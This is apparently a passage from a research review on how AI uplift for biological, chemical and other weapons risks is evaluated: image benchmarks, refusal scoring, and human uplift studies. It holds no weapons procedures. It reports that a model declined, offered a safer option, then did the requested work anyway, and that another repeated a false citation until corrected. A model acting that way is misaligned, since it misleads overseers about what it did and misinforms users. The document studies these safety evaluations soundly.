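In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the order. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports that covered the same concepts, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Newspapers had since printed some of the ideas. Warren refused, holding that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that the press had only speculated. He considered mentioning many ideas that might matter quite different from specifying the right ones. He quoted an earlier ruling that readers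 discount rumours but tend to believe an official in a position to know.

The order did not keep the secret out of print. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources for it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper then published another letter that disclosed the secret, and the government dropped its case. An appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on the collation argument.

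The way the case ended favours the defendants, since outsiders did trace the information to public sources. But physicists wrote the Argonne letter, and they had the expertise that Warren thought most readers lacked. They could also tell from the well-publicised lawsuit that Morland was on the right track.

### Explaining a drawing the user already holds

Officials and the judge worked from different statutes, but they considered much the same things.

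| | Arms-export rules | Energy rule | *Progressive* rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Exclude taught principles and general descriptions | Requires specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information | Separate specifying an idea from mentioning it |
| Usefulness to an attacker | Cover what someone requires to make, operate or repair a weapon | Covers what could be useful in planning an attack | Ask whether a country could build the bomb sooner |
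| Availability elsewhere | Exclude the public domain | Excludes records the government must release on request | Compare the article with the public literature |

These tests give odd results when a user uploads a drawing and asks a model to explain it. If bicycle hubs were weapons and the maker had never published the 1999 parts drawing, a copy of the parts list would be technical data, even though the user already had it. An explanation of how a locknut holds a cone in place would be a commonly taught principle, and arguably so would the advice to loosen the cone a fraction of a turn. The definition of technical data would therefore cover the parts list, which helps the user least, but might not cover the advice, which helps most. The separate rule on defense services could cover that advice if the user was foreign and if a company counts as furnishing assistance when its model answers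 a stranger.

If a weapons drawing were public, explaining what it shows would add nothing that the export rules control. But a model might also correctly infer a dimension that the drawing omits. That dimension might be unpublished, and it is unclear whether the drawing's public status would cover it.

The energy rule depends mainly on how the user got the plan. Someone who signed the Commission's agreement might break it just by uploading the file, because the AI company is probably not an authorised recipient. If the user stole the plan, the Commission's main safeguard, control over who receives the document, has already failed. The "could be useful" test can't replace that safeguard, because it would cover almost any accurate explanation of a substation plan, including one for the technician who maintains the substation. The Commission deals with this by checking who is asking, which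 a public chatbot usually can't do. A model could detect the words "DO NOT RELEASE", which the Commission requires on the cover of protected filings, but a file that never went to the Commission may not have them.

Warren's reasoning is the closest of these to a measure of uplift. If a user has one complete and correct drawing, explaining it adds little of what worried Warren, though it could still help a reader who could not follow the drawing. If the user has six rival sketches and the model picks out the correct one, the answer could save a great deal of time, even though the model discloses no new sketch.

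### The aggregation problem

Picking the right sketch is one case of the aggregation problem, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately become sensitive when combined. Suppose a beginner has five questions about rebuilding a hub, and online forums offer four plausible answers to each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. A page that lists the five correct answers rules out the other 1,023, even though every answer on it was already public.

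How much the page helps depends on whether the beginner can test the answers one at a time. If so, there are only fifteen wrong answers to eliminate, and the page saves an afternoon at most. If the hub works only when all five answers are right, and a failure doesn't show which ones were wrong, the page helps far more. The district court found something like this second case: public sources suggested several possible bomb designs, but none correctly described the one the United States used.

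The energy rule partly addresses aggregation. Companies must, where feasible, separate out protected details and information that "reasonably could be expected to lead to" their disclosure. The Commission may also treat several requests as one, but only if it suspects that someone split them up to avoid fees. Combining data is risky when it keeps the details and connects them, but it can also make the data less sensitive. A region's total electricity use, for example, reveals much less than the load on each line. The 2026 petitioners ask whether a designation should end early once data are "sufficiently aggregated or de-identified".

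The main objection is that almost all synthesis does this. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and review articles bring scattered facts together and sort the good from the bad, and language models do the same in many of their answers. If a combination can be secret while all its parts are public, a writer can confirm that every source is public and still break the law. The exclusion for public information would then protect very little, and clearer explanations would attract more suspicion.

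This objection defeats a general rule but is weaker against a narrow one. The government limited its own argument to immediate, direct and irreparable harm, and the case concerned the most destructive weapon ever made. A narrow rule could also require that the combination specify something no public source does, and that the likely reader could not have assembled it in a reasonable time. Warren had to judge such matters from sworn statements by experts who flatly disagreed, and he decided against appointing his own panel because he expected it only to add more opinions. People who evaluate AI models can test these matters by experiment.

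Another way to narrow the rule is to consider the recipient. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh (2004) observed that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided whether the First Amendment should have an exception for information that helps people commit crimes. According to *Recommended Reading*, a summary of the article on the blog Freedom to Tinker, he would generally allow such speech, but one of his exceptions is for speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. A magazine's publisher can't tell its readers apart, but a chatbot answers one person at a time, and that person has sometimes explained what the drawing is for. A model could therefore explain drawings to most people and refuse those who reveal a harmful purpose, but this wouldn't stop users who keep such a purpose to themselves.

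## Tests of models alone on images, figures and diagrams

The simplest experiments on document reading test a model without a user. Researchers give the model an image and a question, grade the answer, and compare the score with specialists' scores on the same questions. These experiments can't measure uplift, since nobody is being helped, but they do show how good the help could be, because a model that misreads a photograph will usually give bad advice about it.

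### Photographs from the laboratory bench

UK AISI's image tests simulate a novice who gets stuck while following a laboratory protocol. Each question combines images with a message worded the way a novice might ask for help with a problem, such as picking out the colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or interpreting an instrument's reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three types of question, which the institute does not name.

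For a long time the models' answers were far worse than the advice a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025 models outscored the experts for the first time in the institute's tests. The institute averaged twenty attempts at each task, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky answers.

Models had passed experts on the institute's written troubleshooting questions a year earlier. The institute's reported 90% advantage over experts in troubleshooting also comes from written questions. Experts scored 44%, so a relative advantage of 90% would mean the best models scored a little over 80%. The earlier success on written questions suggests that models could troubleshoot from a description before they could from a photograph, though the image questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to the images.

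Of the tests in which a model works alone, this one comes closest to measuring actionable assistance. It reaches the level of adapting or troubleshooting because each question concerns a specific fault that an imaginary person has run into. These requests for help are unusually good, though, because the question writer knew what had gone wrong and could choose a picture that showed it. A real novice may photograph the wrong dish or fail to notice that anything is wrong, and participants in laboratory trials don't necessarily send photographs at all.

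### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public benchmarks that AI companies use most often in their assessments of biological risk. The nonprofit SecureBio created it to imitate how virologists routinely show a colleague a picture of a failed experiment and ask what happened.

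According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, many of them at a conference, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The average contributor had almost six years' experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with a search engine, and SecureBio discarded the ones they could answer. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

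Each question describes a situation in the laboratory and offers between four and ten statements about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the scoring that SecureBio prefers: an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A bicycle version might describe a wheel that spins freely in the hand but drags once the rider closes the quick release, followed by five statements:

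- the cones are slightly too tight
- closing the quick release compresses the axle
- the hub needs larger balls
- loosening a cone by a small fraction of a turn is a sensible next step
- the rim needs replacing

The statements about the balls and the rim are false, and the rest are true. Someone who ticked the statements about the cones and the loosening but missed the one about the axle would score zero, despite knowing how to fix the wheel.

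Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although SecureBio gave them only questions that matched their declared specialities and, as Epoch AI notes, let them use the internet. All-or-nothing scoring partly explains this low score. If someone judges each of five statements correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, their chance of earning credit is p⁵. An expert who is right about 74% of statements would score 0.74⁵ ≈ 22%, and a model that is right about 88% would score 0.88⁵ ≈ 53%. The model makes a little under half as many errors and scores more than twice as high. Pure guessing would earn credit only 1 time in 32, since five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of ticks.

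The correct answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio attributes the experts' low scores to individual virologists being worse than expected at identifying that consensus, and the models' higher scores to training material that includes advice from across the field, scattered through papers, patents and online forums. A model that beats the experts on this test is therefore a better guide to what a group of experts would say, but its score isn't evidence of knowledge that the field as a whole lacks.

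In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the top score, 43.8%. It beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A year later SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat all the virologists. Other 2026 results come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, and *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

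| Model | Source | Score | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% | April 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 52.0% | No refusals |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 54% | Version of the test not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | *Section 2* | 57.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | about 54% | Developer's content filters off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 55.5% | Set of 350 questions |
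| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 55.8% | 63.1% if refusals count as correct |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | SecureBio, reported by OpenAI | 57.8% | Refused questions left out |

Differences of two or three points in this table mean very little. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same questions. With 322 questions and a score near 50%, a different set of equally hard questions could easily change the score by about three points. The testers also handled refusals differently and did not all use the same number of questions. The rise since o3 is much larger than any of these effects.

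An advantage on this test probably overstates the average advantage of having a model, because SecureBio removed the questions that a search engine could answer. A model helps least with those questions, and people would also face them in practice. SecureBio would reply that the average matters less than the places where people get stuck. It concedes that asking the test's detailed questions already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing to ask them.

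### How much the images add

About two-thirds of the questions include an image, so it is tempting to compare a model's score on the full test with its score on the text-only questions, which SecureBio plots separately. If F is the score on the full set, T the score on the 101 text-only questions and I the score on the 221 with images, then

F = (101T + 221I) / 322

The GPT-5.5 version's score of 52.0% amounts to about 167 correct answers. Even if it got every text-only question right, it must also have got about 66 of the questions with images right, or 30% of them. If it scored 60% on the text-only questions, it scored about 48% on those with images.

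So the model must have done fairly well on questions that came with images. It is much harder to show how the images affected its score. The text-only questions are about different problems, so a gap of twelve points could mean that the model is less accurate when it has to read images, or just that the virologists tended to attach pictures to harder problems. A question may also include an image that the model doesn't need, like the photograph of the dragging wheel.

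A better experiment would ask each image question as written, without the image, and with an expert's description in place of the image. A lower score without the image would show that the model had been using it. Any gain from replacing the image with the description would show how much the model misses when it reads the image itself.

SecureBio has two text-only tests modelled on the VCT, and models score higher on both than on the VCT itself. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the one about general molecular biology and 64.7% on the one about human pathogens. The higher scores are consistent with images making questions harder, but the tests also cover different subjects.

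xAI tested its models on FigQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about figures from biology papers. Grok 4 scored 29% and Grok 4.20 scored 66%, an improvement that xAI attributes to multimodal training. On the VCT, which tests troubleshooting, Grok 4 scored 55% and Grok 4.20 scored 54%. If weak vision had been holding Grok back on the VCT, its VCT score should have risen too.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the Grok results. xAI did not state whether it ran the full test or only the text questions, and better image reading would not be expected to change a text-only score. A chart with labelled axes is also very different from a photograph of cells. Even so, these results are the best evidence here that a model can get much better at reading without giving better practical advice.

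Knowledge of the particular field seems to matter more. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5.5 extra training in the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that this version matched or beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except a set of virology questions from SecureBio, which was also the only test that OpenAI describes as multimodal. But the model had no special training in virology, so the images may not be why it scored lower.

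### Figures, tables and microscope images

FigQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research that Laurent and colleagues released in 2024. The model sees a figure without its caption, so it has to work from the axes, labels and panels. A companion test, TableQA, does the same with images of tables. Both tests reach the level of interpreting but don't include questions about what to do next.

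In April 2026, Grok 4.20 scored eleven points below the human score of 77% on FigQA. Stronger models have come out since. xAI says published human scores probably underestimate how well specialists do on questions about their exact subject.

The successor, LABBench2 (2026), has nearly 1,900 tasks and is noticeably harder for the same models. Its questions about figures and tables come in several versions. In one the model receives the image, in another the whole paper, and in a third it has to find the paper itself. This change is useful because a model that fails only the third version would be just as helpful to someone who already has the document.

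Published figures are also flawed as test material because the paper and its findings may have been in a model's training data. For SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.5, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the pre-release models. One model correctly interpreted two figures from an unpublished study, which could not have been in its training data, and judged their significance properly. Two figures are far too few to estimate a success rate.

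The same scientists also found that the model sometimes attributed claims to a published paper that the paper did not support. When they questioned it further, it repeated the false conclusion until they pointed out the mistake. A reader who can't check the paper would be unable to make that correction.

MicroVQA, by Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, written by biologists. Some require interpreting what an image shows. Others require inferring what is missing, by choosing a hypothesis that would explain the image. The rest require choosing the next experiment, which is close to adapting or troubleshooting, except that the experiment is meant to answer a research question and doesn't have to work with particular equipment.

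The best model of early 2025 scored 53%. That score is out of date, but two other findings are less so. When the researchers first turned the biologists' questions into multiple-choice form, models could often find the answer from the wording alone, so the researchers had software rewrite the questions repeatedly until that stopped working. Any test that pairs an image with a written list of options could have the same weakness. The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by cause. Although the models knew a good deal of biology, they often misjudged what was in the picture, and these errors of perception were the most common kind, ahead of gaps in knowledge.

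### Molecules and chemistry equipment

*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) describes MaCBench, which tests the same skills in chemistry and materials science. The benchmark follows the order of a research project: extracting data from published papers, carrying out an experiment, and interpreting the results. In the experiment part, the model answers questions about photographs of equipment and laboratories, but doesn't carry out any experiments itself.

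Models did well when they only had to recognise something, as in naming common laboratory equipment or matching a hand-drawn molecule to its written formula. They did badly when the answer depended on how things were arranged. For example, they were hardly better than chance at naming the relationship between two isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. They also named the objects in a photograph of a laboratory much more reliably than they judged whether the laboratory was safe.

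The researchers also gave models the same information as an image and as text, a comparison that the VCT's text-only subset can't provide. The models usually did better with the text. Because the chemistry was identical, much of the difficulty was in reading the image. Models also lost accuracy as a task took more steps.

MaCBench mostly tests interpreting, and some of its questions about results require inferring what is missing. The models it tested are now old. OpenAI's newer medicinal chemistry test combines understanding chemical structures, predicting how a drug will behave and deciding how to improve it. This is closer to a chemist's work, but it makes errors harder to trace, because a model could lose marks by misreading a bond or by making a poor prediction about a molecule it read correctly.

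### Engineering drawings

Fewer public tests use engineering documents, and those rarely concern misuse. Doris and colleagues (2024) built DesignQA from the rulebook of a competition in which students design and build small racing cars. A model receives rules, dimensioned drawings and images of computer-aided designs, and must find a rule, identify a part, or decide whether a design complies.

Compliance questions are the most demanding in DesignQA. To decide whether a part is large enough, a model must find the right rule, find the part in the drawing, read the correct dimension and compare it with the rule. The models of 2024 struggled to find relevant rules, recognise components and read drawings correctly. DesignQA mainly tests interpreting, though compliance questions also require a model to apply general instructions to a particular design, which is a modest form of adapting.

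Piping and instrumentation diagrams, the plant diagrams of factories and waterworks, are harder still. They use standard symbols, short codes and several styles of line. A model can transcribe every code on the sheet and still fail to identify which valve is on which pipe. Crossing lines do not always join, and a pipe may continue on another sheet.

Models have trouble with engineering drawings partly because the sheets are so large. The largest image that newer Claude models accept has about 3.75 million pixels. An A1 sheet scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 70 million, so the software would shrink it to less than a quarter of its original width and height. A letter 2.5 millimetres tall would then be about seven pixels tall. Viewing the sheet in sections keeps the letters legible, but it cuts through the pipes, and the model then has to match them from one section to the next.

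Small errors also accumulate when a question requires a model to follow several connections in a row. If the model reads each connection correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow a route of ten connections correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Engineers have responded by building specialised software. *Transforming Engineering Diagrams* (Stürmer et al., 2024) describes a system trained to detect symbols and the connections between them together, and to output the diagram as a network. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams* (Alimin et al., 2025) describes a method that uses a plant's structured digital data instead of a picture. The data is turned into a network of components and connections, which a language model uses to answer questions. Both projects concern the level of interpreting. The second also shows that image reading matters only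 when the picture is all the user has, because an engineer with the original digital file doesn't need a model that reads images.

Errors in spatial relations and connections thus turn up in both chemistry and engineering, which fits the warnings in Anthropic's guide for developers. Current models may make far fewer of these errors. Developers have published much less about this than about virology, and they present it differently. xAI's card for a later model, Grok 4.6, puts five engineering tests, with names like PartBench and CADBench, under the heading "Engineering acceleration". That heading lacks the word "safeguards", which appears in the headings for cyberattacks and for biology and chemistry.

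### Choosing an answer and giving advice

Multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting, as in the VCT, are hard to place among the five levels. They require more than comprehension, because the model must work out why an experiment failed or what to do about it, and no description of the image contains that answer.

But the multiple-choice question already contains much of what a helper would have to supply, since one of its five options mentions the cones. Unlike a test-taker, someone helping with a dragging wheel must think of the cones unprompted, perhaps ask whether the wheel also drags with the quick release open, and explain the repair to a person who may not know what a cone is. The question writer has also selected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, which is often half the work of diagnosis.

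The ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench has no images, but its results suggest how much the question format can affect scores. Each question describes a published protocol with an error, reports the failed result and asks for the correction. On the multiple-choice version, Grok 4.20 scored 79%, the same as people. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers, and considers this version harder and more realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, both below the 54% that OpenAI estimates for an expert at the 80th percentile.

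The drop isn't all due to the format, since the models are different and OpenAI compares them with stronger-than-average experts. Models also do well on some other open-ended questions. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench asks for written answers to 156 questions about unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves, with realistic mistakes added. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, well above the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%. Models also beat experts by a wide margin on UK AISI's open-ended written troubleshooting questions.

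It seems that current models can produce expert-level diagnoses without a list of options, but that an evaluator can't tell from a multiple-choice score how often they will. Scoring can also understate a model's ability. The VCT gives no credit for an answer that misses one true statement, even if following that answer would have fixed the problem.

### Refusals and saturation

A model that declines to answer a question earns no credit, but its refusal reveals nothing about whether it could have answered. Testers deal with this in three ways. If a test has N questions, of which a model answers c correctly and refuses r, its score could be:

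- c / N, which counts refusals as wrong
- (c + r) / N, which counts them as correct
- c / (N − r), which leaves them out

How refusals are counted can decide whether a model reaches a warning level. OpenAI has a 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on which it treats 80% as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% with refusals counted as correct. Those scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Leaving out the refusals would give 38/44, or 86%, so the model is below the warning level only when refusals count as wrong.

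Astra scored 55.8% on the VCT, or 63.1% if every question it refused is counted as correct, so it refused about 7% of the questions. OpenAI treats the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in its reported scores mostly to the extra refusals rather than to greater ability.

SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out of its scores, which works well when a model refuses only a few. When a model refuses many, the questions it answers may not be representative of the test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on human pathogens but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. If it tended to refuse the harder questions, which often sound more dangerous, that score would overstate its ability. SecureBio therefore marks such results on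 its charts.

Some refusals also contain part of the answer. SecureBio saw this in GPT-5.5 on tests where a model uses software to complete biological tasks. The model would decline, propose a safer alternative, and then do work that satisfied the original request, so anyone who only counted refusals would record these responses as safe.

Developers can measure ability without these complications by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for its tests of more advanced biological design. A helpful-only score is the right one for judging what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but ordinary users get the version that refuses.

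Tests can also become saturated, meaning that higher scores no longer reliably indicate greater ability. This can happen well below 100%. OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching this point, although GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of its questions right. One reason is that Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5, though the difference may be noise. Errors in the answer key could also limit scores. SecureBio found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and once models outscore the people who wrote the key, it is no longer obvious whether the models or the key is wrong.

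Memorised questions can inflate a score too. Astra scored 57.8% on the original VCT and 57.7% on a second version from SecureBio. These scores give no sign that the model had memorised the original questions, but the more the two versions overlap, the weaker this evidence is.

Models can still score higher on the VCT, but their scores have largely stopped affecting decisions. Every GPT-5.6 model exceeded OpenAI's warning level of 31%, which is close to the 80th percentile of the experts, and a higher score would leave the model in the same category. OpenAI placed Astra in its "High" category for biology and chemistry partly because of such scores. It described this as a precaution and noted that studies of people working in real laboratories might still change its conclusion.

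## Controlled studies of people working at a computer

To benefit from a model's advice, a person has to ask for it, understand it and notice when it is wrong. The easiest way to study this is to give people a written task, let only some of them use a model, and grade what they write. Participants handle no materials, so researchers can study topics too dangerous to test in practice.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as no significant difference. That year OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild benefit from the model, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

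### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices with the much stronger models of mid-2025. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a scientific or technical education and could program. Most did one long task, either with models or without.

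The eight sets of tasks included the VCT, LAB-Bench, SecureBio's text-only tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and longer problems that required programming. Participants could spend up to 90 minutes on a single VCT question and up to 13 hours on the longest task. The comparison group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. The other participants could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

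Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is actually an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is a chance of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%, in agreement with the paper's "over 17%". Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. Novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong, although several of the tests give no credit for partly right answers.

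On the VCT alone, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Some of that gap arises because SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine. The comparison group was made up of non-experts with a search engine, so they were almost certain to score low.

The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, including the VCT. On the fourth, the molecular biology test, the experts stayed ahead by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while a novice could take up to 90 minutes. The results therefore show that a beginner with good models and more time can match a specialist's fairly quick answer, but not that the beginner has become a specialist.

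UK AISI, a government institute, tested something closer to practical work by asking people without a scientific background to write a virology laboratory protocol. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute's trends report gives only the ratio and the interval, so the absolute gain is unclear. The same ratio would fit a rise in the success rate from 1% to about 4.5%, or from 10% to about 34%.

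Writing a feasible protocol is harder than answering a multiple-choice question correctly, because one missing component can make the whole protocol useless. The institute uses a ten-point scale to grade protocols that models write by themselves, and any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential component. It has also tested some of those protocols in a laboratory to check that the scale is valid. Few other studies that grade written work include such a check.

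### Models that beat the people they help

In many of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the models scored higher without a human. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who could ask them anything. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. On the human pathogens test, both scored about 41%.

So people often had a correct answer available but submitted something else. More than four-fifths of the participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Verification can introduce errors when the person checking knows much less than the source. For example, a beginner who reads that a bicycle hub should feel slightly loose in the hand may think this is wrong and tighten it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred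 more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also had to choose which model to use, and some will have relied on weaker ones.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers think working back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended problems. That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it, because some participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

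These results complicate the usual assumption that testing a model alone exaggerates what its users could do, because someone with bad intentions who simply copied the model's answers would have outscored most of the participants. But copying is enough only when the whole task is to give an answer. On a multiple-choice test, the person needs to do little more than pass on the model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues saw signs that even some written answers contained text taken directly from a model. A high score in such a study may therefore be very weak evidence of what the participant has understood.

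It also matters whether people can tell good advice from bad, and both groups were badly overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those with only the internet about 35%. The models therefore slightly improved people's judgement of their own answers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the figure comes from software that searched participants' comments for complaints, and people don't always mention a problem. The same software detected refusals by a model in the comments of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who weren't supposed to have a model. Many of the questions also concerned problems that legitimate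 researchers have, so it was often reasonable for a model to answer them.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published a much larger study in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 novices completed usable plans for causing harm in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Participants had usually taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear field had no minimum coursework requirement because ordinary physics courses teach little about weapons. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other fields because they doubted beginners could act on a model's advice, and excluded experts because experts may not need it.

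Everyone worked in one of three groups.

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the same plan with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

The researchers measured the model's effect on creating a plan by comparing the treatment-only group with all the first-day plans from the other two groups. They measured its effect on revising a plan by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the model. Many plans would have improved anyway, because crossover participants had four more hours and a fresh look at their own work.

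At least four experts graded each plan, two on the science and two on practical matters such as the chance of being caught. Where two graders disagreed widely, another expert joined them. None of the graders knew which plans had involved the model, and staff removed phrases that would have revealed this, such as a participant's remark that the model had suggested something.

Gupta and colleagues list 12 technical experts for chemistry, 12 for biology, 11 for radiology and 11 for nuclear matters, plus 32 operational experts. These add up to 78, but their conclusion gives the total as 67. The difference is probably because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, since counting those 11 only once gives 67. The numbers of participants in the three groups, added up across the fields, come to 531 rather than the stated 527, a discrepancy too small to affect the findings.

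The rule for "material uplift" is strict. On at least one of the experts' measures, the model had to improve both the creation and the revision of plans, and each improvement had to satisfy two conditions:

- it equals at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10
- it is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction

A study that makes many comparisons will find some large differences by luck, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 0.25% of the time.

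Only the radiological field met the rule. In that field, the model helped most with the technical side of creating plans. Biology, the subject of most other uplift research, gave the least cause for concern. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of plans that people revised, but not the science. In at least one field, the results for creating and revising plans moved significantly in opposite directions, so studying only one of these tasks would have been misleading.

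Requiring both kinds of improvement makes a false alarm less likely. It also keeps the missing control group for revision from undermining the final verdict, since extra time can't explain why people who started with the model wrote better plans. But a model that only helped people improve an existing plan could never reach the threshold, and that is the kind of help closest to document reading. With about 45 people in a typical group, the rule could also miss a moderate effect. The lack of confirmed uplift in three fields is therefore weaker evidence than the confirmed uplift in the fourth.

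Amazon tested the model before release. After the radiological result, it trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. When the test was repeated, the results no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### A keyword test for actionable guidance

Gupta and colleagues set three criteria besides material uplift, and their overall verdict requires all of them. One is the quality of the model's teaching, which experts compared with that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. A field met this criterion if experts rated the teaching as expert level or better for 10% of the sample. Every field did, with results from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. So expert-level instruction was common in fields where the researchers could not confirm that it had made people's plans materially better.

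The reliability criterion compares the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success with the record of real attempts. The threshold for releasing an agent was 55% in chemistry but only 7% in the radiological field, where 3 of 42 known plots had led to a release. Radiological plans passed with an average estimate of 23%, far below the chemistry threshold. The threshold is therefore lowest where past attackers did worst, and the criterion doesn't compare the plans with ones that people wrote without the model.

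The remaining criterion is meant to distinguish actionable guidance from passive information, which is close to the distinction between actionable assistance and comprehension. The researchers collected 50 exchanges that gave instructions and 25 that didn't, and listed words typical of the instructions, such as "procedure", "steps" and "how to". They also listed scientific and technical words, such as "gram" and "liter". A conversation counts as instructional if one of its responses contains at least one word from each list. A field meets the criterion if more than 70% of its model-assisted plans involved at least one such conversation.

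All four fields passed easily, with scores of 96.0% for both biology and the radiological field, 97.0% for the nuclear field and 97.8% for chemistry. The radiological field was the only one with confirmed uplift, yet it tied with biology for the lowest score.

The bicycle hub shows why such a test barely distinguishes instructions from other text. "The drawing doesn't show the steps for assembly, and each ball weighs less than a gram" contains a word from each list, so it would count as instruction even though nobody could act on it. "Loosen the cone very slightly, lock it and try the wheel again" contains none of the example words, although it is the advice the owner of a dragging wheel needs.

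The test is also easy to pass because participants had so many chances. They held 6,829 conversations while producing 353 model-assisted plans, or about 19 conversations per plan. If a fraction q of conversations contain the right words, and conversations are independent, the chance that a plan involves at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁹

If only a sixth of the conversations were instructional (q = 1/6), this already comes to 97%. The published percentages would therefore be much the same if nearly all of them were.

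Gupta and colleagues designed the test to avoid missing real instructions, which is reasonable for a first screening, but it ruled out almost nothing and so is of little use. Many ordinary web pages about chemistry would pass it, and it has no baseline. No list of words could determine whether guidance is actionable, because that depends partly on the person who receives it.

### Biologists in a neighbouring field

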